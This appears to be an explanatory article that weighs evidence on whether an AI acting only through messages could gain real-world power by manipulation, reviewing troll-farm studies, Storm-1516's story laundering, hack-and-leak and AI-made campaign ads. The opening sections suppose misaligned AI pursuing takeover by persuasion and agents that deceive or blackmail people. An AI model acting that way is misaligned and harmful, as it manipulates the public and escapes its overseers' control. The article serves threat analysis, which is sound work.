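# How much real-world power an AI could gain through information manipulation alone

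## What it means for an AI to act only through communication

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts only through communication when it affects the outside world only by sending people text, images or sound. Any physical result happens because someone responds to the message. Such a system has no physical actuators, which are devices that let software move matter directly, such as a robot arm, a drone or the controller on a valve in a chemical plant. A loudspeaker moves air, but any further effect depends on a listener, so it counts as a communication device, like a screen or a printer.

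AI safety researchers ask how much power such a system could gain because they worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. To judge the danger, analysts write a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. Some threat models for an AI without actuators end in a takeover by persuasion, others in a swung election or a fraudulent payment. In all of them, the AI needs people to carry out any physical steps.

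Information manipulation is the use of false, selective or disguised communication to change what people believe, discuss or do. A selective message may contain only true statements, and a disguised one hides who sent it or why. Bengio and colleagues emphasize that the target changes a belief or behaviour without full awareness or understanding, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins. This disagreement affects how to interpret the evidence, because many experiments measure how much open argument persuades people, and their results bear on manipulation only indirectly.

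### Where communication stops

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of evidence from advertising, elections, charity and finance, covers only influence through messages and excludes payment and outright coercion. Promises and threats are hard to classify under this definition. A promise of $500 is a message, but it works by changing what the recipient expects to gain, and handing over the money is a payment. An AI with no money can still influence people with such promises, at least until they learn that it does not pay.

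Breaking into computers is also distinct from communication. It means exploiting a weakness in a system, network or software, usually to get in without permission. An AI that persuades an employee by email to reveal a password is only communicating until it uses the password to log in, which is a break-in. Similarly, an AI that posts a false report about a company is only communicating unless it also sells the company's shares shortly beforehand, which is trading.

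Real operations often combine these methods. The Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election, for example, used invented American personas, paid advertisements and documents stolen by hackers. AI agents, systems that use tools and pursue goals with little human oversight, could combine them too. Bengio and colleagues mention agents that buy products, deal with third parties, and send gifts to targets or blackmail them. The overall effect of such a campaign is poor evidence of what the words did alone. A threat model that gives the AI a bank account also assumes access that the AI would not get from a chat window.

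### The chain from message to outcome

For a message to change the world, six things have to happen, and the chain can break at any of them.

1. The AI sends a message. A developer's filter or a platform's ban can stop it.
2. The message reaches a person. An account without followers may reach nobody.
3. The person pays attention to it instead of scrolling past.
4. The message changes what the person believes, or what the person expects to gain or lose by acting. Some people reject it, and others agreed already.
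5. The person acts. Plenty of people change their minds and do nothing about it.
6. The act changes an outcome. One more vote in a landslide does not, and neither does a payment order that a second official refuses to sign.

The second link is exposure, which strictly means that a message actually reaches a person. A study that shows only how many people could have seen a message measures potential exposure, and actual exposure may be far lower.

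Communication researchers have used chains like this for decades, many of them borrowed from the psychologist William McGuire. Huhman, Heitzler and Wong (2004), in *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, applied McGuire's stages of attention, comprehension and acceptance to a US government campaign that encouraged children aged 9 to 13 to be active. They expected to lose a percentage of the audience at each stage, and concluded that only very high awareness would produce an effect large enough to measure in the population. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Persuasive Space Graphics*, a study of handwashing among British schoolchildren, lists a longer version of McGuire's scheme, with twelve steps that begin with exposure and end with a new pattern of behaviour. If half the people who reached each step passed it, about one person in 4,000 would complete all twelve.

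That arithmetic is only an illustration, since nobody has established that people lose interest at an even rate or even take the steps in order. Huhman and colleagues thought that younger children might go straight to the activity without first forming an intention. In *From awareness to behaviour*, a study of an Australian campaign on overweight, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) note that campaigners commonly use such step-by-step models but have rarely tested them. It is therefore safest to use the chain as a checklist of what anyone claiming influence has to show.

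Researchers have measured part of this chain. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) shortens it to two steps, taken from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In the first experiment, 5,198 people in an online panel either watched an unrelated video or were given an argument that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The argument came in a chatbot conversation or in a video of a teacher. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, of which roughly 5 remained about a month later.

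However, the participants had agreed to take part, and the survey put the argument in front of them, which researchers call forced exposure. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a trial of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, objects that material must get people's attention before it can have any effect, and such designs supply attention that the material may not attract by itself. Chen and colleagues then tested whether people would pay attention by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If the lasting 5-point effect applied to those 73, about four people would hold a different opinion a month later. The experiment also measured opinions about tuition rather than votes, but its estimates of the cost per vote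 count each changed opinion as a vote.

AI has made content very cheap to produce, but it has done less to make it cheap to distribute. Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. An assistant that people choose to open is different because it already has their attention.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the percentage point (pp), the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 52% is 2 pp, or a 4% relative increase.

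A standard deviation (SD) effect expresses a change in units of how widely people's answers vary, so that researchers can compare results from a five-point scale with those from a yes-or-no question. When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, one SD is 50 percentage points (pp), so a shift of 5 pp is 0.1 SD. The size of an effect in SDs depends on which variation it is measured against. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) uses data from 9,256 American towns, only some of which had received Fox News, a conservative cable channel, and estimates that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 pp. The paper describes the lower figure as 0.1 SD, measured against the variation between towns in how far the vote moved from 1996 to 2000, which was about 4 pp. Measured against the variation between individual voters, a 0.4 pp shift is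 less than 0.01 SD.

A further distinction separates the effect of being assigned to a treatment from the effect of receiving it. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow review. Gerber and Green chose voters at random for a doorstep visit urging them to vote. Door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, a gain of 2.4 pp for the whole group on the visiting list. But the canvassers made contact with only 27% of the households on it. If the campaign did nothing for people whom nobody reached, the entire gain came from that 27%, and the effect of receiving a visit was about 9 pp. Both numbers are correct. The smaller describes what the campaign achieved and the larger what a conversation on the doorstep does. (Simply comparing people who answered the door with people who did not would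 mislead, because the two groups may differ in how often they vote anyway.)

DellaVigna and Kaplan went one step further with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already doing what it urges, who do it because of the message:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of people who act, and e is the share exposed to the message. T and C stand for the treated and control groups, and y0 is the share who would act without any message. Suppose 52% of the treated group and 50% of the control group act, the message reaches 40% of the treated group and none of the control group, and y0 is 50%. Dividing 0.02 by 0.40 gives 0.05, and dividing that by 0.50, the share who would not act without a message, gives a persuasion rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 treated people, the message reaches 400. Half of those would have acted anyway, which leaves 200 to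 persuade. The two-point difference between the groups amounts to 20 extra people who act, or 10% of those 200.

Media with very different effects on the vote can have similar persuasion rates under this formula. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare Fox News, the independent Russian television station NTV, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. The effects on the vote were 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points, respectively, while the persuasion rates were 11.6%, 10.2% and 20%. The rates are much closer together because the formula accounts for how many people each one reached, which varied widely.

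The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as exposed, which researchers often have to guess. When DellaVigna and Kaplan counted everyone who recalled watching Fox News in the past week as a viewer, they estimated that the channel had persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican audience. When they counted only people whose diaries showed at least one full half-hour of viewing, the estimate rose to between 11 and 28%, although the votes were the same. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of causal rhetoric in politics, shows the same sensitivity for the effect of blame on donations. The implied rate rises from 0.94% to about 9.45% as the assumed reach falls to a tenth.

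*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) sets out a deeper problem. It defines the persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that he or she would not have acted without it, which excludes "preaching to the converted". The paper shows that the usual formula does not, in general, give this rate for any actual population, since the people a message reaches may differ from everyone else. In a town where 80% vote anyway, a campaign might write only to half of the other 20%. If 30% of those recipients vote as a result, turnout rises by 3 percentage points and the true rate is 30%. The formula gives 150%, because it assumes that 80% of the recipients were voters already. According to the abstract of the paper's published version, the usual measure often overstates the true rate. It can also understate it, for instance when a partisan channel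 attracts mostly partisans. A persuasion rate is therefore a rough guide to how strong a message is, and a reader should ask how exposure was measured before comparing two rates.

### Close votes and famous successes

None of these measures shows whether anything important changed. DellaVigna and Kaplan applied the middle of their estimates, 0.55 pp, to Florida, where Fox News reached about a third of the population, and estimated an effect of 10,757 votes. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Even the lowest value inside their confidence intervals, 0.12 pp, gives more than 2,300 votes. The calculation assumes that Floridians responded as voters did elsewhere in the sample, but Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the general size of the effect with new data and found that it had grown by 2008. A campaign that lifted a losing candidate from 30% to 40% would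 shift the vote about eighteen times as much as the 0.55 pp estimate without changing who won.

The Florida election was so close that it is a useful example but can also mislead. The margin was 537 votes, so anything that moved a few thousand votes was decisive, including causes that had nothing to do with persuasion. Nobody knew the margin in advance, and people single out this election because it was so small.

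Most well-known cases of influence have passed through a similar filter. People remember cases of high leverage, where the real-world effect was large relative to the messages, money and access used. Failures seldom leave a record, so these cases don't show how often a method works. Suppose history records ten forged messages that each caused a crisis. The same ten records would exist whether people had sent twenty such forgeries and succeeded half the time, or sent 10,000 and nearly always failed. The filter can also hide successes, since a covert operation that succeeds completely may never come to light.

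Researchers who have counted failed attempts at persuasion have found many. Reviews of advertising experiments that DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite found no detectable effect for a large share of advertisements. In tests that the brewer Anheuser-Busch ran in the early 1960s, sales went up both where the firm advertised more and where it advertised less, and it cut its advertising in most markets. A famous success proves that persuasion can work, and a well-documented one can show which steps succeeded and why, but estimating the odds of the next attempt requires counting the failures too. Low odds are more reassuring when people would shut the sender down after its first exposed attempt than when it can easily try thousands of times.

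## Covert social media campaigns and mass opinion

Troll farms, organisations whose staff run large numbers of fake social media accounts, are the closest precedent for an AI that tries to shift public opinion through messages alone. The workers never meet the people they write to, most of their messages cost almost nothing to send, and they can try again when a post fails. The most closely studied troll farm is the Internet Research Agency (IRA) of St Petersburg, which had close links to the Russian government. It ran an influence operation (an organised campaign, often by a state and often covert, to affect a target audience through information) against the United States before and after the 2016 presidential election.

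### How a troll farm works

The IRA's staff were mostly in their twenties. They worked twelve-hour day and night shifts and were told to post at times that suited American readers, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). Estimates of the workforce depend on who is counted. More than eighty employees worked on the English-language project in July 2016, while *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives a figure of 400 for the team that produced the content.

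A worker posed as an American and hid the office's location with a proxy service, which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Some accounts blended in with real users for months before they gained any influence. Once real people followed an account, they did much of the distribution by reposting its material to their own followers. Members of Donald Trump's family and campaign staff shared material from one such account, @TEN_GOP.

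The posts mostly favoured Trump, or encouraged people on the left to vote for a third party or stay at home. The IRA also bought advertisements. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that appeared on Facebook in the name of a Black American group and urged readers to boycott the election. The IRA targeted it at users whose listed interests included Martin Luther King, Jr. and African American history.

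The social media campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) took a lot of labour. Twitter (now X) attributed 3,841 accounts and 2.9 million English-language posts to the IRA, and Almond and colleagues found that the agency's output fell by 35% on Russian public holidays.

### Who could have seen the posts

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of the campaign's reach and effect. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers retrieved everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts each person followed, a total of 1.2 billion posts. They searched these for posts from the accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

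About 63% of the participants had at least one IRA post in their feed. Since roughly 51 million American adults used Twitter, this suggests that at least 32 million people could have seen one. Facebook's often-quoted figure of 126 million is also a count of users who could have seen the material over two years.

Exposure was very uneven. One percent of participants, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median participant had no IRA posts in their feed. The posts also went mainly to people who needed no persuading, since strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the content that reached participants' feeds.

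The IRA's posts were also outnumbered. In the final month, the average participant's feed contained about 4 of them a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

### What happened to opinions and votes

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign to see whether those with more IRA posts in their feeds had changed more. They looked at eight policy issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, general ideology, and how far apart people thought the two candidates were (perceived polarisation). They found no meaningful relationship. The estimates averaged 0.05 SD for people's own positions and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD.

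That rules out a large effect but not a modest one. In the chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues, the effect that remained after a month was 5 percentage points, or about 0.1 SD, which would fall within these limits.

The result for votes is more precise. The researchers simulated how the participants would have voted without any IRA posts, and estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

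A gain at the top of that range would probably not have decided the election if it had been spread evenly across the country. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among Twitter users is about 0.16 points across the whole electorate, assuming users voted at the same rate as everyone else and the posts affected nobody off the platform. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have shifted by about 0.33 points. Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77, and Hillary Clinton needed all three. An even shift would have flipped only Michigan, but an effect concentrated in those states might have flipped all three.

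*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) studied the same organisation a year later, using 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. It counted interactions with the IRA, such as liking a post or following an account, and measured six outcomes in October and November 2017, including feelings about the other party, political views and the mix of political accounts that people followed. It found no detectable change in any of the six. The people most likely to interact with IRA accounts already followed mostly accounts from their own side, and even among those who did interact, the IRA made up only about 0.1% of their Twitter activity.

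This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The main comparison had only 44 people who first met an IRA account between the two surveys, so their average has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment. A longer comparison included 213 such people and again found no effect, but it covered only how liberal or conservative people called themselves, and Twitter had suspended many of the accounts by then.

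### What the null results leave open

Both studies cover only one platform, but the IRA was also active on Facebook and Instagram. Both are also observational, because it would be unethical to send Russian propaganda to randomly chosen voters during an election. They could overstate the posts' effect if people who were already moving towards Trump followed more accounts that shared IRA material, or understate it if they counted posts that people never read.

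Eady and colleagues also leave out the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and others published, which were part of the same wider effort and reached voters through ordinary news coverage. They did not measure trust in elections either, but they suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to raise doubts about whether the result was legitimate. A covert campaign can therefore matter through the reaction to its discovery, as may also have happened when Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled.

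### Ordinary campaigns do little better

The null results are less surprising because even professional campaigners, who speak the language natively and have legal access to voters, mostly cannot change votes easily. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and added nine new ones. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero in both sets.

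Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. The first exception matters for an AI that can run many trials. In one state, a canvassing group used early experiments to choose whom to visit and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls and experience.

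*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election's legitimacy, turnout or opinions of Trump. The confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations on Trump's favourability and about 0.7 percentage points on turnout. This evidence is much stronger than that from the Twitter studies because users were assigned at random.

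However, 46% of the presidential advertisements on Facebook asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade, and the parties showed them mainly to their own supporters. Allcott and colleagues also warn that advertising may work better earlier in a campaign, or in less polarised elections with less news coverage.

Advertising can be worth its cost even when its effect is too small to detect. In a Cato Institute brief on the study, the researchers calculate that $1,000 of additional advertising produced at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who changed sides. Earlier research estimated that television advertising produced about 6 votes per $1,000. The true online figure may be zero, but the experiment cannot rule out that these advertisements were better value than television.

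### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's explanation, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), is that people have evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them. If listeners believed everything, he argues, speakers would exploit them, listeners would do better to stop paying attention, and human communication would not have lasted. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When these checks give no reason to accept a surprising claim, people tend to reject it.

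Mercier argues that propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already think, which fits the IRA's audience of strong Republicans. He also argues that many false beliefs have little influence on behaviour, because people who repeat a rumour often don't act as they would if they fully believed it.

This argument is weaker when the source is disguised. Readers can discount a message from the Russian government, but if it seems to come from a neighbour who shares their politics, they judge it on false information about its source. To be vigilant, readers also need something to check a claim against. American voters in a presidential race know the parties, hold firm opinions and hear from both sides every day. They know far less about a distant country or an obscure local office, so the average effect of zero found in general elections is a poor guide to persuasion on those subjects.

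### Studies that do find effects

Kim and colleagues studied Facebook advertisements instead of unpaid posts, and turnout instead of opinion. About 13,500 people installed software that recorded every advertisement they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified advertisements that seemed designed to keep people from voting, all from sponsors, including the IRA, that had not reported to the authorities. They matched the participants to official voting records. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen such an advertisement and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points, after the researchers weighted the two groups to match on 35 characteristics.

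This study measured exposure and voting more directly than the Twitter studies did. It may also have examined an easier task, since staying at home is a smaller step than switching sides. But advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote, for reasons that the 35 characteristics miss. The result also depended on the comparison group. People who saw the suppression messages did not have significantly lower turnout when they were compared separately with people who saw no political advertisements and with people who saw other political advertisements.

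There is even more reason to be cautious about the paper's larger numbers. It converts the gap into 4.7 million lost votes. That is about 1.86% of all American adults, which implies that every one of them saw such an advertisement. Kim and colleagues also estimate a drop of 17.3 points among non-white voters in battleground-state counties where minorities were the majority. That is nearly twice the effect of a doorstep conversation in Gerber and Green's New Haven experiment, and the estimates for some of these small groups are imprecise.

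Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays as a natural experiment because the holidays have no obvious connection with American politics except through the trolls. On the PredictIt betting market, the Republicans' chance of winning the presidency was about 0.9 percentage points lower on 15 Russian holidays than on the days around them. The relationship passed the paper's statistical tests, but with only 15 dates, a few unrelated news stories could have greatly affected the result. Betting prices reflect what traders expect, and a one-point change in the odds of winning corresponds to a much smaller change in the vote. Using the same method, the researchers found no effect on the general mood of Twitter posts or on the odds for the 2020 election.

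The most convincing positive result comes from an experiment on a different subject. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) examined TikTok creators who present China favourably and have no explicit tie to its government. It identified 204 such accounts and estimated that they typically earned $400 to $800 a month from this content, so a state can benefit from such videos without paying for them. About 10% of the creators' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of videos from Chinese state media.

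The researchers then built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained the creators' videos, some state media, and some only entertainment. In most feeds, people could skip any video. The creators' videos improved opinions of China, including its economy and political system. State media made opinions of China worse, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants watched the two kinds of video at about the same rate, so the difference did not come from attention alone.

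The vigilance argument would predict this result if people were judging the messenger, and the result suggests that a likeable, apparently independent messenger can overcome their wariness. The most effective videos mostly praised China's advanced economy, a subject on which few Americans have strong partisan views. But the survey immediately followed the viewing, so it cannot show whether the change lasted, and favourable videos about China are rare in real feeds. Opinions about a foreign country also affect votes and policy only indirectly.

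### What AI changes in production

DCWeekly, a propaganda site that posed as a Washington news outlet, began using AI in September 2023, which let researchers compare its output before and after. The site belonged to a Russian-linked network that researchers call Storm-1516. Most of its articles served to make it look real so that it could also carry invented stories. Before it adopted AI, the site copied articles from partisan outlets almost word for word. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, dated the change from the sudden appearance of original wording and from notes by OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that the operators had accidentally left in articles. Some notes revealed instructions to favour Republicans or to be cynical about American support for Ukraine. Others showed that the AI was scoring news stories by importance, presumably to help choose which ones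 to rewrite.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. Output had slowed shortly before the change, so a comparison with that slow period would have exaggerated the gain. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, because the AI could translate Russian state media and give mainstream articles the desired slant.

Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using GPT-3 and ten published after. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so in statistical terms, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. GPT-3 had matched text written by human propagandists and partisan journalists, and models have improved greatly since then.

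However, the survey gave participants the articles to read, and the study did not measure how many readers the site had or what they did afterwards. It shows that AI made articles cheaper to produce without making them less persuasive to those who read them. The IRA already had plenty of content, and its main difficulty was that little of it reached people who did not already agree. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this argument about AI in general in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), saying that the supply of misinformation already exceeds the demand for it.

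AI could help with distribution too, by running accounts around the clock for the months it takes to build a following. An operator could also test thousands of messages and audiences, as the canvassing group in Kalla and Broockman's work did on a small scale. The DCWeekly study didn't measure either of these uses, and it didn't test conversation, in which an AI can answer each person's objections. Conversation has produced larger effects than static text in some experiments.

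### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-made advertisements on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that by October campaigns had spent over $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements, compared with $50,000 in 2024 (Shuham, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, 2026). More than 80% of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and their allies, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The Wesleyan project counted more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, and Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that most of them did not disclose this to viewers.

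Republicans then lost races for both high and low offices. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the politicians opponents most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic AI-made imagery of a real person), and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

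The results alone do not show whether the advertisements swayed anyone. Without them, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if voters resented the deception. Talarico encouraged that resentment with an advertisement that attacked the AI-made ones as lies, and another Talarico advertisement, about data centres, carried the label "Made by humans, not AI." An experiment like that of Allcott and colleagues, which removed advertisements for randomly chosen users, could distinguish between these possibilities. It would also need to measure trust, since *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt genuine recordings as well.

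## Planted stories and leaked documents

Researchers who studied the 2016 troll farm detected no change in people's opinions or votes. But a covert campaign can also change what people talk about, which communication researchers call agenda setting. News coverage influences which subjects people consider important and which side of a subject comes to mind first, even when it doesn't change anyone's position. People who keep hearing that a foreign president owns yachts may doubt every story and still argue about corruption instead of the war.

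### How a story is laundered

Narrative laundering is spreading an invented story in a way that hides its origin. Its three stages take their names from money laundering. Placement means planting the story somewhere obscure, layering means passing it through intermediaries that look more credible, and integration begins when real people and news outlets repeat it themselves.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, used this method to blame the United States for AIDS. In 1983 *The Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created, printed a letter supposedly from a respected American scientist. The letter claimed that the virus came from a US military laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Few people noticed until 1985, when a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the claim and cited *The Patriot*. The citation made a Soviet invention look like Indian reporting. An East German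 scientist, Jakob Segal, then supplied technical-sounding arguments for the claim. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

Ross and colleagues found in 2006 that as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed AIDS came from a US government laboratory. It is unclear how much of that belief came from Moscow. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, which gave people another reason to suspect the government.

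Storm-1516, the Russian-linked network behind the DCWeekly site, now goes through the same stages in days. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, it typically plants a claim on a website that imitates a real news outlet and then spreads it through anonymous accounts on X. It also relies heavily on paid influencers. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, traced 77 of the network's stories and found that influencers with large followings did most of the spreading, with no widespread use of bots. Paying influencers lets Storm-1516 reach existing audiences without spending months building its own, as the Internet Research Agency did for its fake accounts. One American influencer told CNN in 2024 that a Russian agent had paid only $100 for posting a fake video of voter fraud.

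The Storm-1516 network has been growing. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that Russian influence operations, with Storm-1516 prominent among them, overtook official state media in 2025 as the largest source of the false claims about the war that NewsGuard has recorded. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the network produced stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the network's servers and AI tools.

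An AI without money could write the stories but would have to persuade influencers to post them for free. That may be feasible when a story suits their followers, but Viginum described a campaign that paid influencers.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured how much such stories change public discussion. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 false stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti sports car. The stories implied that Western aid had paid for these purchases.

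These stories are unusually easy to trace. Linvill explained to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before Storm-1516 did, and that nobody could discuss the story about Zelenska's jewellery without using the word. For each story, the researchers calculated what share of the X posts naming Zelenskyy or Zelenska also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the four weeks before release, the week of release and the four weeks after, and did the same for Google searches. They then compared each story's figures from the week of release onward with those from the four weeks before.

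Keywords alone could mislead, because a new accusation might replace an old one. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort a random sample of 40,000 posts into those that alleged or implied corruption, those that debunked such claims, and those on other subjects. The table gives the level before release and the average change from that level in percentage points.

| Period | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts alleging corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
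|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

In the week after a story appeared, about 8% of the posts about Zelenskyy concerned it. X carried about 75,000 posts a day that named the couple, so 8% would be about 40,000 posts in an average week. The stories also added to the talk of corruption instead of displacing earlier accusations, but that increase was gone a week later. By the third week after release, none of the three measures differed reliably from its starting level.

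As the effect of each story wore off, Storm-1516 released another, a pattern Warren and colleagues compare to repeated doses of a medicine. The 11 weeks of extra accusations raised the average share of posts alleging corruption over the full 78 weeks by about one percentage point, or a tenth of its usual level. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but few people shared their work. Posts alleging corruption outnumbered posts debunking the claims by more than 27 to 1.

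The language model agreed with human coders on only 73% of a test set and missed about two in five of the posts they counted as alleging corruption, so the true level of such allegations was probably higher than 10%. The weekly changes are more reliable than the level, provided the model was no better at spotting Storm-1516's accusations than anyone else's.

Bots could also have inflated the counts. The researchers repeated the analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, since bots tend to have few, and the effects were as large or larger. The rise in Google searches also suggests real people were paying attention.

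These results may not apply to the rest of the campaign. The 11 stories were only 17% of the network's known output in the period, and researchers have probably missed some stories that nobody repeated. The paper's estimate that Storm-1516 influenced 7 to 10% of discussion on all its chosen topics assumes that the other stories did equally well.

### From attention to policy

A post that mentions Cartier may repeat the story, question it or make fun of it, and someone who searches for it may be checking whether it is true. The study therefore shows that the stories got attention, but not that anyone believed them. Warren and colleagues do not claim that the stories changed opinions.

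The researchers argue that a campaign can influence policy without changing beliefs. Earlier research on Twitter found that American legislators tend to follow the topics their supporters discuss. If a fabricated story fills those discussions, a legislator may conclude that voters care about it. The researchers cite Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, who shared a link to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. The story also reached the Senate. After Zelenskyy met senators in December 2023, the Republican Thom Tillis said that some opponents of aid had argued that people would buy yachts with the money.

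These examples show that the story reached people with power over the decision, but not that it changed what they did. Greene had opposed aid to Ukraine long before the story appeared. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, after a delay of several months that also involved a dispute over the US-Mexico border.

Warren and colleagues also argue that the studies that found no effect from the Russian troll farm could have missed one. Those studies compared people who had received the troll farm's posts with people who had not. Anyone who heard the same claim from a friend or a news programme would count as unexposed, so the comparison would miss any effect that reached both groups. This is a sound objection to treating the null results as proof that influence operations fail, but it is not evidence that the troll farm changed opinions.

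### The Democratic emails of 2016

In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal private documents and publish them to shape news coverage. The material is usually real, so fact-checkers cannot refute it. The attackers deceive the public by hiding who chose the material and why.

The operation against the Democrats began in March 2016, when GRU officers sent an email disguised as a Google security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. The email gave them access to more than 50,000 of his messages. In April they broke into the networks of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party. They published some documents on a website called DCLeaks and under the name of an invented hacker, Guccifer 2.0, and passed others to WikiLeaks, which had a large audience among journalists.

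On 22 July, three days before the party's convention, WikiLeaks published about 20,000 DNC emails. Some showed staff disparaging Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the nomination. Two days later, the DNC's chairwoman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation. Her resignation is the clearest effect of the operation, because it came so soon after the leak and the emails were the obvious cause.

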